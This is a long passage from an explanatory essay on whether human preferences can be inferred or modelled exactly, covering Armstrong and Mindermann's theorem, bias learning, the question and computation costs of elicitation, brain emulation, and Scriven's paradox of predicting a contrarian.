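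The result fails without the assumption, because someone could design a language in which the friend's account has a one-character name and every other account takes pages to write out. To do that, however, the designer would already have to know which account was right.

These results don't yet show that simplicity favours the wrong account. Under the usual conversion of length into probability, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so an account that is only 10 bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. The friend's account could be the shortest by that much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't the shortest, but they offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem. An account that people would accept has to include how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to include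 answers to questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people differ over which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles.

The conjecture could be wrong. If Ana's brain weighs utilities and then makes certain errors, the shortest description of her behaviour may include those utilities, and the maximiser would be the same description with some extra code. Even then, the choice between her true wants and their exact opposites would depend on a difference of a few bits. The size of that difference varies with the programming language, and no later observation could correct a mistake. This problem also affects Charlie Steiner's proposal to score preferences by the bits they save. Among accounts that predict Ana perfectly, the maximiser and the minimiser come within c bits of the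 best score, so his method needs its separate test of which models are agent-shaped.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent agent, because running that agent takes about as long as computing the behaviour. Some critics suggest requiring the utilities and the rule to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could then describe a person as indifferent in half of all situations and as a maximiser in the other half.

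### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out inferring utilities from behaviour alone, and the argument about simplicity makes it unlikely that adding a preference for short descriptions would be enough to infer them. Neither prevents prediction, since the observer in the theorem predicts everything correctly from the start.

If every utility function fits the data, as in the theorem, the data don't support an approximate model any more than an exact one. The modeller can build either only after assuming something about how Ana chooses or what she is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because it concerns what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. They compare the situation to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies by itself how they ought to be.

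Anyone who infers preferences in practice makes such an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both fields assume that people maximise the reward they expect, given their beliefs. This assumption has practical benefits. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists could not learn the effects of a tax cut directly from past data, so they estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated the effects. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the same assumption implies that Ana simply wants to watch late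 at night, and it is much less safe for habits people regret than for a drive to work.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong's post *Anchoring vs taste: a model* describes an agent who sees a film clip and then states a price for a bar of chocolate. In one clip, somebody spins a wheel to decide what to pay for the bar, and it lands on £0.01 or £100. The agent offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another clip, somebody bites into the bar and shows whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 if it has no nuts and £3 if it does. Most of us would say that the wheel biases the agent and that the agent likes nuts, although it offers the same two prices in both cases.

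Armstrong divides the agent into a modeller, which works out what is relevant, and an assessor, which takes the modeller's output and returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly. When there are nuts, the modeller includes them in what it passes to the assessor. When there is a wheel, the modeller passes on only the question of what the chocolate is worth, so the wheel's number reaches the assessor only through the film, and it still affects the price. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that whatever the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to what the agent wants. Under this assumption, the wheel's effect on the price is a bias, while the effect of the nuts reflects a taste.

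A second agent offers the same prices, but its modeller passes on the number from the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent prefers chocolate that appears alongside high numbers, and its liking for nuts is a bias. Facts about a person's inner workings can therefore distinguish between accounts of their preferences that fit their behaviour equally well. But the observer still has to supply Armstrong's assumption, since nothing in either agent's wiring makes it true, and has to identify which part of a real brain is the modeller.

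He finds the second agent's preferences ridiculous for a human being, and this reaction may be useful. According to *Three anchorings*, almost everyone agrees that hearing a number biases the price a person names soon afterwards, and nobody claims that people value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard. This agreement suggests that people use similar internal models to interpret one another. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the same conclusion from their theorem, arguing that because people do manage to work out what others want, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

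A modeller could copy these shared assumptions, and for ordinary cases this seems the most practical reply to the theorem. The model would then be only as good as the human judgements it copies, and it would repeat any errors that people have in common. It would also have no clear answer where people's judgements differ. If a customer pays more for chocolate because the shop is beautiful, some people will call that a bias and others will say that she is paying for the experience of shopping there.

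Another approach would derive the assumptions from evolution. Some researchers treat apparent biases as the best use of limited mental effort in the environment in which humans evolved, and this view could indicate which choice rules to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

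### Asking people, and looking inside them

Asking Ana why she watched television doesn't by itself reveal her preferences, because speech is behaviour too. Suppose she says at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed. Her remark only adds a row to the table, and the maximiser now wants both to watch the episode and to say those words at breakfast. To treat the remark as evidence about sleep, we have to assume that such remarks are usually accurate. The post *Normative assumptions* considers this assumption for expressions of regret and then for speech in general, and it warns that people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. The assumption is still much weaker than that of perfect rationality, and most people would accept it in Ana's case.

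Questions can also reveal preferences that a person isn't currently acting on. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a person's preferences by the judgements she would make after a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. She need not answer aloud, as long as the prompt makes her imagine two situations and judge one of them better. Each prompt has to be the first within a period of, say, a week, so that earlier ones don't influence her reaction. Some prompts raise questions that are new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe.

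Each question has to be the first one the person is asked, so nobody could put them all to one person, and a machine would have to estimate most of the answers. The post concedes that different wordings will produce contradictory judgements, and that some prompts will partly create the preference they are meant to reveal. The definition assumes that first reactions count, which could avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it doesn't specify which of two conflicting first reactions counts for more.

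In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to consider whether examining the brain would reveal a person's preferences. Alice is playing against Bob. She holds two kings, which make a full house with the cards on the table, and she loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and have estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The utility functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

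If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to infer what she wants. If the code calculates her chance of winning from the cards and keeps her in the game when that chance is above one half, she wants money. If it calculates the chance from Bob's manner and keeps her in when it is below one half, she is pursuing Bob. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of inference, because the code contains more information than her behaviour. But we would have to be confident that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no labels, a difficulty Aronowitz raised about brain data.

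### Learning people's biases from many tasks

A machine-learning researcher might prefer to learn the choice rule from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) starts by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out a new choice rule for each task, but not a person who consistently minimises their utility. The paper therefore also assumes either that the observer knows the person's utilities in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly.

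Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some of the twelve kinds of agent planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. Half of the twelve kinds also chose with some randomness. A neural network learned the choice rule and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to plan a route and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

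| What the method assumes or does | Reward collected, average over all agents | Reward collected, perfect agent | Actions predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumes the noisy-choice rule | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learns the rule from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learns rule and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 85–86% | 86–89% | 63–64% |
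| Learns rule and rewards together, without that start | −4 to 3% | −4 to 3% | 63–72% |
| Uses an exact planner instead of a neural network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

(The ranges cover two ways of training the network, and a negative percentage means that the route ended up among squares to avoid.)

On average, learning the rule worked better than assuming one. The last two rows show that prediction error was no guide to recovery error in this experiment, as the theorem would lead one to expect. Without the assumption of near-perfect planning, the better-trained network predicted 72 per cent of the perfect agent's actions, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of the actions, partly because several moves were often equally good, but it recovered nearly all of the reward.

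Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. That holds for the perfect agent, where the exact planner collected 98 per cent. But across all twelve kinds of agent, the exact planner did worse than the learned rules because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones. More importantly, none of the agents was human. People may well use different shortcuts in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption behind both learning methods.

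### Learning from doubtful decisions

Some choices reveal much more than others, given a modest assumption. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let t, a number between 0 and 1, be how bad the doctor considers a needless treatment, and 1 − t how bad the doctor considers a missed heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected harm is (1 − q) × t from treating and q × (1 − t) from not treating, so treating is better when q is greater than t. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 10 per cent therefore regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

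If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, so observing their decisions would never reveal t. Decisions in doubtful cases reveal it quickly. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to find t to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence.

Under some technical conditions, an observer can find t even if the doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the rest of the file, and even without knowing in advance which information she ignores. But if the observer knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, t can remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

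This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assumptions exclude their degenerate accounts. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, so she isn't a minimiser. They also assume that she makes the best use of whatever information she considers, so she isn't indifferent, treating the same patients whatever she wanted. A single number describes her priorities in all cases, so the observer can't invent a new want for each patient. The observer must also know how likely a heart attack was in each case. These assumptions are believable for a doctor at work, though the last is demanding. They are harder to defend for Ana at eleven at night, when it is unclear what the correct decision is.

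Errors can be informative too, if the observer knows what kind they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two people who are still discovering what they like. The first person's average loss per choice shrinks to zero. An observer who always copies her latest choice will soon do nearly as well as she does, but no method is guaranteed to recover her utilities. Once she has settled on the ramen at a restaurant, for example, her orders don't show whether the curry was a close second. The observer can still order for her without knowing this, as long as the ramen stays on the menu. The second person chooses by the noisy rule, with a known β, and her estimate of her own utilities improves quickly enough. She still orders the curry now and then, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes it, so the observer can eventually recover all her utilities up to a constant.

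## How many questions and how much computation an exact model would need

Even if the tenant has a complete ranking of flats and answers every question about it truthfully, the agent still has to ask the questions, and someone has to do the calculations. The amount of work depends mostly on how many features of a flat matter to her and how they combine.

### Counting the comparisons

If each flat is described by n yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony, a lift or a parking space, there are N = 2ⁿ possible flats. The agent wants to learn her whole ranking of them, and he may only ask which of two flats she prefers. Ignoring ties, there are N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so he needs at least log₂(N!) answers, however he chooses his questions. For large N, this is about N × (log₂ N − 1.44).

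The table assumes that she answers one question every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day, which makes 5,760 answers a day.

| Features | Possible flats | Minimum number of answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | under 3 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,770 | a day and a half |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 19 million | 9 years |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 31 billion | 14,600 years |

An agent can help someone rent a flat without knowing her whole ranking. To find her favourite among all possible flats with 20 features, it has to see every other flat lose a comparison, which takes about a million questions, or six months. If only 20 flats are on the market, it needs 19 questions and three minutes. The enormous numbers in the table come from requiring the model to be exact over the whole domain.

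Knowing that she likes every one of the features doesn't help much. Of the possible flats, 184,756 have exactly ten of the twenty features. None of these has all the features of another plus extra ones, so knowing that she likes every feature doesn't help to rank them. Ranking these flats alone takes about 3 million answers, or 17 months.

An exact utility function also records how strongly she prefers one flat to another. To learn this, the agent has to ask about gambles. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider a person who accepts a lottery over m options if its expected utility reaches her minimum standard. Their method pairs an option she rejects with one she accepts and adjusts the odds between them until her answer changes. They have to assume that all utilities are multiples of some small number ε, because finitely many yes-or-no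 answers can't single out one real number. Under that assumption, the number of questions grows in proportion to m × log(1/ε), and in the worst case every method needs a number of questions at least proportional to m. For flats with 20 features, m is about a million.

### Assuming that features add up

The usual remedy is to assume that each feature has a weight and that a flat's utility is the sum of its features' weights. Twenty weights then replace a ranking of a million flats. If a feature comes in degrees, like floor area, the model multiplies the weight by the amount.

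Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used this assumption to find out what people want from a system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared pairs of policies by six outcomes, including the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished answered 40 questions on average before the method had estimated their six weights to its target accuracy. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average, so people may lose patience long before the method has enough answers.

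The estimated weights predicted 76 per cent of the participants' answers to ten further questions. The errors could come from careless answers or from preferences that don't fit the additive formula. Zilberstein and colleagues also gave three language models the earlier answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The language models weren't restricted to the additive formula, but they predicted at most 79 per cent of these participants' answers, compared with 82 per cent for the weights. This suggests that assuming additivity did little to reduce accuracy here, but the evidence is weak because the language models may have done worse for other reasons.

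In other cases, no additive model can fit the person's preferences. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe a diner who prefers meat to fish if the wine is red, and fish to meat if the wine is white. An additive model gives meat the same advantage or disadvantage whatever the wine, so it gets at least one of these comparisons wrong, however much data it is fitted to. The modeller can add numbers for combinations of features. With 20 features, covering every pair takes 190 extra numbers, and covering every set of three takes another 1,140. Covering every combination brings the total back to about a million.

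### A lower bound that holds for any kind of question

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, for one task, no other kind of question can do better than comparisons. The task is to find the outcome with the highest total utility for two people, assuming only that neither ever minds getting more of any objective. In the worst case, the number of bits the two people have to communicate grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

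With twenty objectives, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them. The proof assigns one outcome to each choice and gives each of two people a private list of these outcomes. Each person assigns utility 1 to the outcomes on her own list and 0 to everything else on offer. The total reaches 2 only for an outcome on both lists, so a method that always finds the best outcome can also tell whether the lists overlap. Computer scientists knew that this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of items that could be on the lists. A comparison with three possible answers (one option, the other, or too close to call) conveys at most 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

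The theorem is about serving two people, but it also implies a limit on modeling one. Anyone with exact models of both people could compute the best outcome, so obtaining the two models must take at least as many bits in total as finding that outcome does.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the exact maximum. If the first person names any outcome on her list, which takes 18 bits, the total is at least half of the maximum. (If her list is empty, the second person names one.) The utilities in the proof are also strange, since few people would be delighted by thousands of unrelated outcomes and indifferent to all the others.

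### Predicting her answers without learning her weights

Even when features add up, the number of questions and the amount of computation the agent needs depend on whether he wants to predict the tenant's choices or recover her weights, and on who picks the questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) first considers an agent who cannot choose which comparisons he sees. If the tenant makes no mistakes, he can soon predict her answers to further comparisons of the same kind. The number of examples he needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and in inverse proportion to the error rate he tolerates.

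Recovering her weights from the same examples may be impossible. Suppose that in every pair the agent has seen, one flat was larger, cheaper and closer to her work. She always took that flat, and he can predict with certainty that she will do so again when offered such a pair. But however many of these pairs he has seen, he has learned nothing about how she trades space against rent, so he will be guessing when she first has to choose between a large, expensive flat and a small, cheap one.

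Random errors can make the tenant's preferences easier or harder to learn. If she follows the noisy-choice rule, the agent can estimate her weights from how often she errs, provided the pairs differ from one another in enough ways. But if the two flats in a pair are very close, errors can mean that it takes many questions to establish even which one she prefers. Ge and colleagues prove that, without limits on how close the flats in a pair may be, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

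Suppose she picks the better of two flats 51 times in 100. The agent would have to ask her nearly 7,000 times to be 95 per cent sure that the flat she picks more often is the better one. With β at 1, the flats differ by 0.04 points of utility, which is worth 2 euros of rent a month to her at the earlier exchange rate. The agent needs all those questions to rank the flats exactly, but it can skip them if it tolerates a regret of 2 euros a month.

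An agent who can choose the questions does much better. Ge and colleagues describe a method that constructs pairs of options so that each answer cuts the remaining range of one weight roughly in half. For 20 weights that sum to 1, about 115 such questions bring the estimate to within 0.05 of the truth. Answering them would take the tenant 19 minutes. If she makes random errors, the agent repeats each question and uses the majority answer. The method needs features that vary by degree, and some of the pairs may include flats that nobody would build.

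The agent may also need only a good rule for making decisions. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, put no restrictions on the utility function and look for the best rule in a limited class. They show that it is enough to estimate the utilities in a sample of cases, without learning what the person would want in all the others. But a simple rule will make some mistakes, and the modeller has to know which are worse. If a rule for recognising roadside objects can't get both a stop sign and a postbox right, the person has to compare the two mistakes, because questions about each object separately won't show which matters more. Questions that cover more cases at once allow a better rule, but they are harder to answer.

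### Computing with the answers

A compact model can be easy to write down but hard to use. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a list of rules such as "with fish, white wine is better than red, other things being equal". Such rules can describe preferences in which the value of a whole option isn't the sum of the values of its parts, without listing the full ranking.

To find out whether a network ranks one meal above another, a program looks for a chain of single changes that leads from the worse meal to the better, with each change an improvement according to some rule. Suppose a diner always prefers meat to fish, and likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Starting from fish with white wine, changing the fish to meat is an improvement, and so is then changing the white wine to red, so she ranks meat with red wine above fish with white wine. With many attributes,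 a chain may have to change the same attribute back and forth, and the number of outcomes it could pass through doubles with each added attribute.

The difficulty of the search depends on which attributes influence which. According to *CP-nets* (2011), if the influences form a tree, in which each attribute depends on at most one other, the time grows only with the square of the number of attributes. If attributes can depend on several others, the problem can be NP-complete even when there is never more than one path of influence from one attribute to another. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponentially growing time in the worst case. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that three influences on each attribute are enough to make the search this hard. Goldsmith and colleagues consider networks with loops, where, for example, the choice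 of wine depends on the food and the choice of food depends on the wine. The problem is PSPACE-complete for these networks, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

Checking whether a person's answers contradict each other also takes computation. Economists have long had a fast test of whether any utility function could explain a person's purchases. In *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, He and Hu (2026) give a fast test for surveys in which a person answers the same questions several times under different constraints. It checks whether one ideal set of answers could explain all the rounds. A naive version would check 2ⁿ patterns for n rounds, but He and Hu prove that with m questions at most 2(m + 1)n of them matter. For 10 questions and 30 rounds, this reduces about a billion patterns to at most 660.

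Real people usually fail such tests somewhere, as the experiments on reversals suggest. The analyst then wants to know the largest share of the answers that one utility function could explain, which economists call the Houtman–Maks index. He and Hu prove that computing it for these surveys is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reports the same for ordinary choice data, and for two other measures of how far a person's choices are from rational. A cruder measure, Afriat's index, measures how much the analyst would have to shrink every budget, by the same percentage, to remove the contradictions. It is quick to compute for many kinds of utility function, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024).

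These hardness results describe how the work grows in the worst case, so small problems can still be easy. A laptop can search a million meals in moments, although a person would need nine years to rank them. The computer becomes the bottleneck when a few rules cover many attributes. A diner might state rules for 100 attributes in an hour, and those rules would apply to about 10³⁰ possible meals.

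### Whether a finite brain makes preferences simple

The most important objection to these counts is that they concern arbitrary preferences, while a person's preferences come from a finite brain. The tenant has never thought about most of the billion flats with 30 features. If she can still compare any two, she must work out her answers from something much shorter than a list, and a model could do the same.

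The size of her brain limits how complex her preferences can be, but not enough to show that an exact model could be learned in practice. Writing down a ranking of the flats with 30 features takes 31 billion bits, or about four gigabytes. Suppose a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, which is one for each connection between neurons on a high estimate. It would then have room for a full ranking until the flats had about 45 features. Beyond that, her ranking must follow from some shorter rule. But brain size alone only limits that rule to 10¹⁵ bits, which she would need 475 million years to convey at one bit per answer.

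The objection therefore depends on her rule being far shorter than her brain would allow. That is plausible, and the heart-transplant study supports it, since six weights were enough to predict three quarters of the answers. Structure can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) calculates the VC dimension of CP-nets without loops. This is the size of the largest set of questions whose answers could come out in every possible combination, so that knowing some of them never helps to predict the rest. For 20 yes-or-no attributes that may influence one another freely, the dimension is 1,048,575, and by a classical result, learning the network exactly can then take at least 435,000 questions. If each attribute depends on at most one other, the same calculation gives a minimum of only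 17, although the true requirement may be higher.

A short rule can still be hard to find. If the tenant's rule fits into 1,000 bits, the answers to 1,000 perfectly chosen questions might identify it in less than three hours. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, and no computer could go through them all to find the questions that divide them best. The agent needs to know in advance roughly what kind of rule she uses, and additivity is one guess about this.

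Exceptions are a bigger problem for exactness. Suppose the tenant's preferences add up perfectly, except that she would never live in a flat with one particular combination of 20 features, because it reminds her of the flat she lived in before her divorce. The agent can't discover this from comparisons unless one of them includes that flat, which is one of about a million. She might tell him about it, and answers in her own words can convey much more than one bit each, but describing an arbitrary ranking would still take too long once there were enough features. If she could convey 400 bits every ten seconds, a ranking of flats with 30 features would take 36 years instead of 14,600, and one with 40 features would take 50,000 years.

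Human preferences are compressible, which is a strong reason to think approximate models are feasible. It is a much weaker reason to think exact models are, because an exact model can't miss even a rare exception.

### Copying the brain instead

If a person's preferences come from her brain, a modeller could try to copy the brain instead of asking her questions. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. To make one, researchers would have to record how the neurons are connected, work out from the record how each connection behaves, and run the result with a simulated body and surroundings.

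A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), estimated that simulating one in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple models of neurons are good enough, and 10²⁵ if the simulation must include the chemistry inside cells. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 exceed the lower figure but fall far short of the higher one.

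Getting the data is the harder part. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and they still can't reproduce all of its behaviour in a simulation. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons. A simulation that used this map and very simple model neurons correctly predicted the role of some neurons in feeding and grooming. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. A cubic millimetre is roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain. As of 2026, mapping a whole mouse brain in such detail is still a goal, and emulating a human being is much further off. Nobody can use an emulation as a preference model today, though none of this shows that one is impossible.

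If the tenant's choices depend partly on random events in her neurons, even a perfect emulation could only match her probability of picking each flat, but that is all an exact model of her choices has to do. The emulation would not come with a ranking of flats, so somebody would still have to question it. An emulation running a million times faster than a person could answer the 31 billion questions about flats with 30 features in just over five days, but it would need 20 years for flats with 40 features. The experimenter could also restore it to its original state after each answer, so that every question would be the first. That would meet the condition in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that no living person could satisfy. If the copy is conscious, there would be strong moral objections to treating it this way.

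The answers would also contain the same mistakes as the tenant's own. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is only to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this problem "easy" because it has no limits on data or computation, but he argues that we still don't know how to solve it. The table doesn't show which actions are mistakes, a gap that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes formally.

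An emulation of Ana would therefore be enough to imitate her, but not to decide whether to switch off her television. Accepting a less accurate model reduces the questions or computation needed for every other task in this section, but it doesn't help with this one, because Christiano asked only for an approximation in the first place.

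## Whether a model can stay exact when it affects the person modelled

In the cases so far, studying a person did not change her choices. But people also react to being modelled. A driver whom an insurer turns down because of his accident record can tell that the insurer expects him to have more accidents, and he may drive more carefully and prove it wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, starts from cases like this and argues for the much stronger claim that in some situations nobody can correctly predict what a person will choose, even with all the knowledge about her that anyone could have.

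### An agent who defies every forecast

Scriven's argument has four premises:

1. The person has to take one of at least two options, and she takes whichever serves her wants best.
2. She wants to falsify the forecaster's prediction, and this matters more to her than which option she gets.
3. She knows all the information the forecaster uses.
4. She can work out whatever follows from that information before she has to choose.

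Suppose the information implies that she will take option A. The third and fourth premises imply that she discovers this, and the first two imply that she then takes something else. The prediction is then false, so part of the information must be false. If all the information is true, it can't imply any prediction of her choice.

The second premise is hard to satisfy. The tenant choosing between flats A and B satisfies it only if proving the agent wrong is worth more than 50 euros a month to her. Few tenants would care that much, but a poker player deciding whether to bluff has a strong reason to prove an opponent's prediction wrong.

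The forecaster in this argument never announces his prediction, so the argument differs from the familiar point that published forecasts can defeat themselves. Reversing his prediction to allow for her contrariness doesn't help him, because she reproduces his whole calculation, including any reversals, and does the opposite of his final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, accept that a forecaster and the person he is predicting may have the same data, know the same laws and calculate without error. They object to the hidden premise that both can do enough calculation to finish. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one of them does, the more the other needs to do. Suppose each needs a minute more than the other has. Then they can't both finish, however much time each has. The forecaster's prediction is correct if only he finishes,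 but he has to guess if only she does.

Lewis and Richardson find no reason to believe that the forecaster and the person can both finish calculating, and they take Scriven's surprising conclusion as a reason to doubt it, though they don't prove it impossible. Without the hidden premise, his argument shows only that for any forecaster there could be a person who calculates too much for him, not that one person could calculate too much for every forecaster. To get the stronger conclusion, Scriven could suppose that there is no limit to how much the person can calculate. But a forecaster could then be unlimited too, and the two would calculate for ever unless the hidden premise is true.

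### Forecasters inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give an example in which the forecaster's speed doesn't matter. The forecaster has to write down a prediction P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time, and the person sees it early enough to react. She always does the opposite, so her action A equals not-P. A correct prediction would need P to equal A, and therefore to equal not-P, which is impossible however much computing power the forecaster has. The same argument applies to machines. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a box that turns on its green light when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and its red light when the prediction is "green".

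Suppose that the world is deterministic, meaning that its laws and its state at one time fix everything that happens later. Suppose also that the forecaster writes 0 whenever he can't find a correct answer. An observer outside this world, whose predictions are not events in it, can work out that the forecaster will write 0 and that she will then choose 1. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism makes everything predictable from outside but not from inside. In their view, Scriven was wrong to say that the information implies no true prediction. They argue that it implies she will choose 1, and that even the forecaster can know this, although he can't write it down without making it false.

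Victor Gijsbers, a philosopher, disagrees about the outside observer. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, he argues that standing outside the world is no help to an observer whose method somebody inside could also carry out. He traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof, which Dorst also compares with the paradox, takes four steps:

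1. Suppose that a program called Oracle gives the correct answer for every program.
2. Write a second program, Contrarian, that runs Oracle on Contrarian's own code.
3. If Oracle's answer is "stops", Contrarian enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrarian stops.
4. Oracle's answer about Contrarian is wrong in both cases, so no program can be what Oracle was supposed to be.

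If we replace "stops" and "runs for ever" with "takes tea" and "takes coffee", Contrarian becomes Scriven's agent. Nobody has to give it the prediction, because it contains a copy of the prediction method.

The two diagnoses are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. An outside observer could correctly predict what a contrarian will do by following the world step by step until she acts. If so, she can't have finished the same calculation before acting, because she would have defied the result. Whether she can defy an outside observer's prediction therefore depends on how much she can calculate in time. Lewis and Richardson argued the same about a forecaster inside the world.

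Takács concludes from Gijsbers's argument that no deterministic system can be predicted. This goes too far, because Turing's proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Anyone can predict that a program which prints one word and stops will stop. Takács also reports Rummens's reply that the halting argument is a formal construction with no bearing on human agents. That reply is reasonable for someone who reasons unaided, but less so for someone who has a copy of the forecaster's software.

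### What the contrarian wants

The contrarian's preferences are easy to describe. Suppose Ana likes tea slightly more than coffee, and likes proving forecasters wrong much more than either. If she has heard no forecast, she takes tea. If somebody tells her which of the two she will take, she takes the other. This is a complete and exact model of her choices between the two drinks, provided that she reacts only to forecasts she hears. The model takes what she has heard as an input, so a forecaster who tells her "tea" can correctly predict "coffee" in a sealed envelope.

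*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) explains why revealed predictions differ from hidden ones. When the forecaster reveals his prediction, it becomes one of the causes of the choice, so he would have to know what he will predict before he can work out what to predict. The paradox therefore limits forecasts that the person hears or can reproduce, but not models of what she wants. Someone can still use such a model to bring her the drink she likes.

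Ana's power to defy forecasts is also limited. With only two drinks on offer, if one forecaster says "tea" and another says "coffee", she can't prove both wrong. Scriven points out that the number of forecasters a person can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options she has.

Most people react more mildly, so a forecast they hear can be exact if it states a probability. Suppose the tenant has a 73 per cent probability of taking flat A if she hears no forecast, and every ten percentage points the agent announces for A lower that probability by two points. Announcing 73 per cent would lower her probability to 58 per cent, but announcing 61 per cent would lower it to 61 per cent, making the forecast correct. For a choice between two options, such a forecast always exists as long as her probability varies continuously with the announced figure.

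Herbert Simon showed the same for published election forecasts. Scriven objects that voters may react abruptly, for example by deserting a candidate as soon as a poll shows him winning, and then there may be no correct figure to publish. Ismael notes that forecasters can ignore their own influence when they predict the tides, but not when they predict elections or share prices.

### When serving a person changes what she wants

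When Ana defies a forecast, she changes what she does but not what she wants. A more practical difficulty arises when someone uses a model to serve a person and changes her preferences in the process. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual framework for sequences of decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions and one fixed utility function. They add a variable for the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgements. Each cognitive state has its own utility function, and the system's actions can change her state. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no strategy is best according to every utility function the person could come to have.

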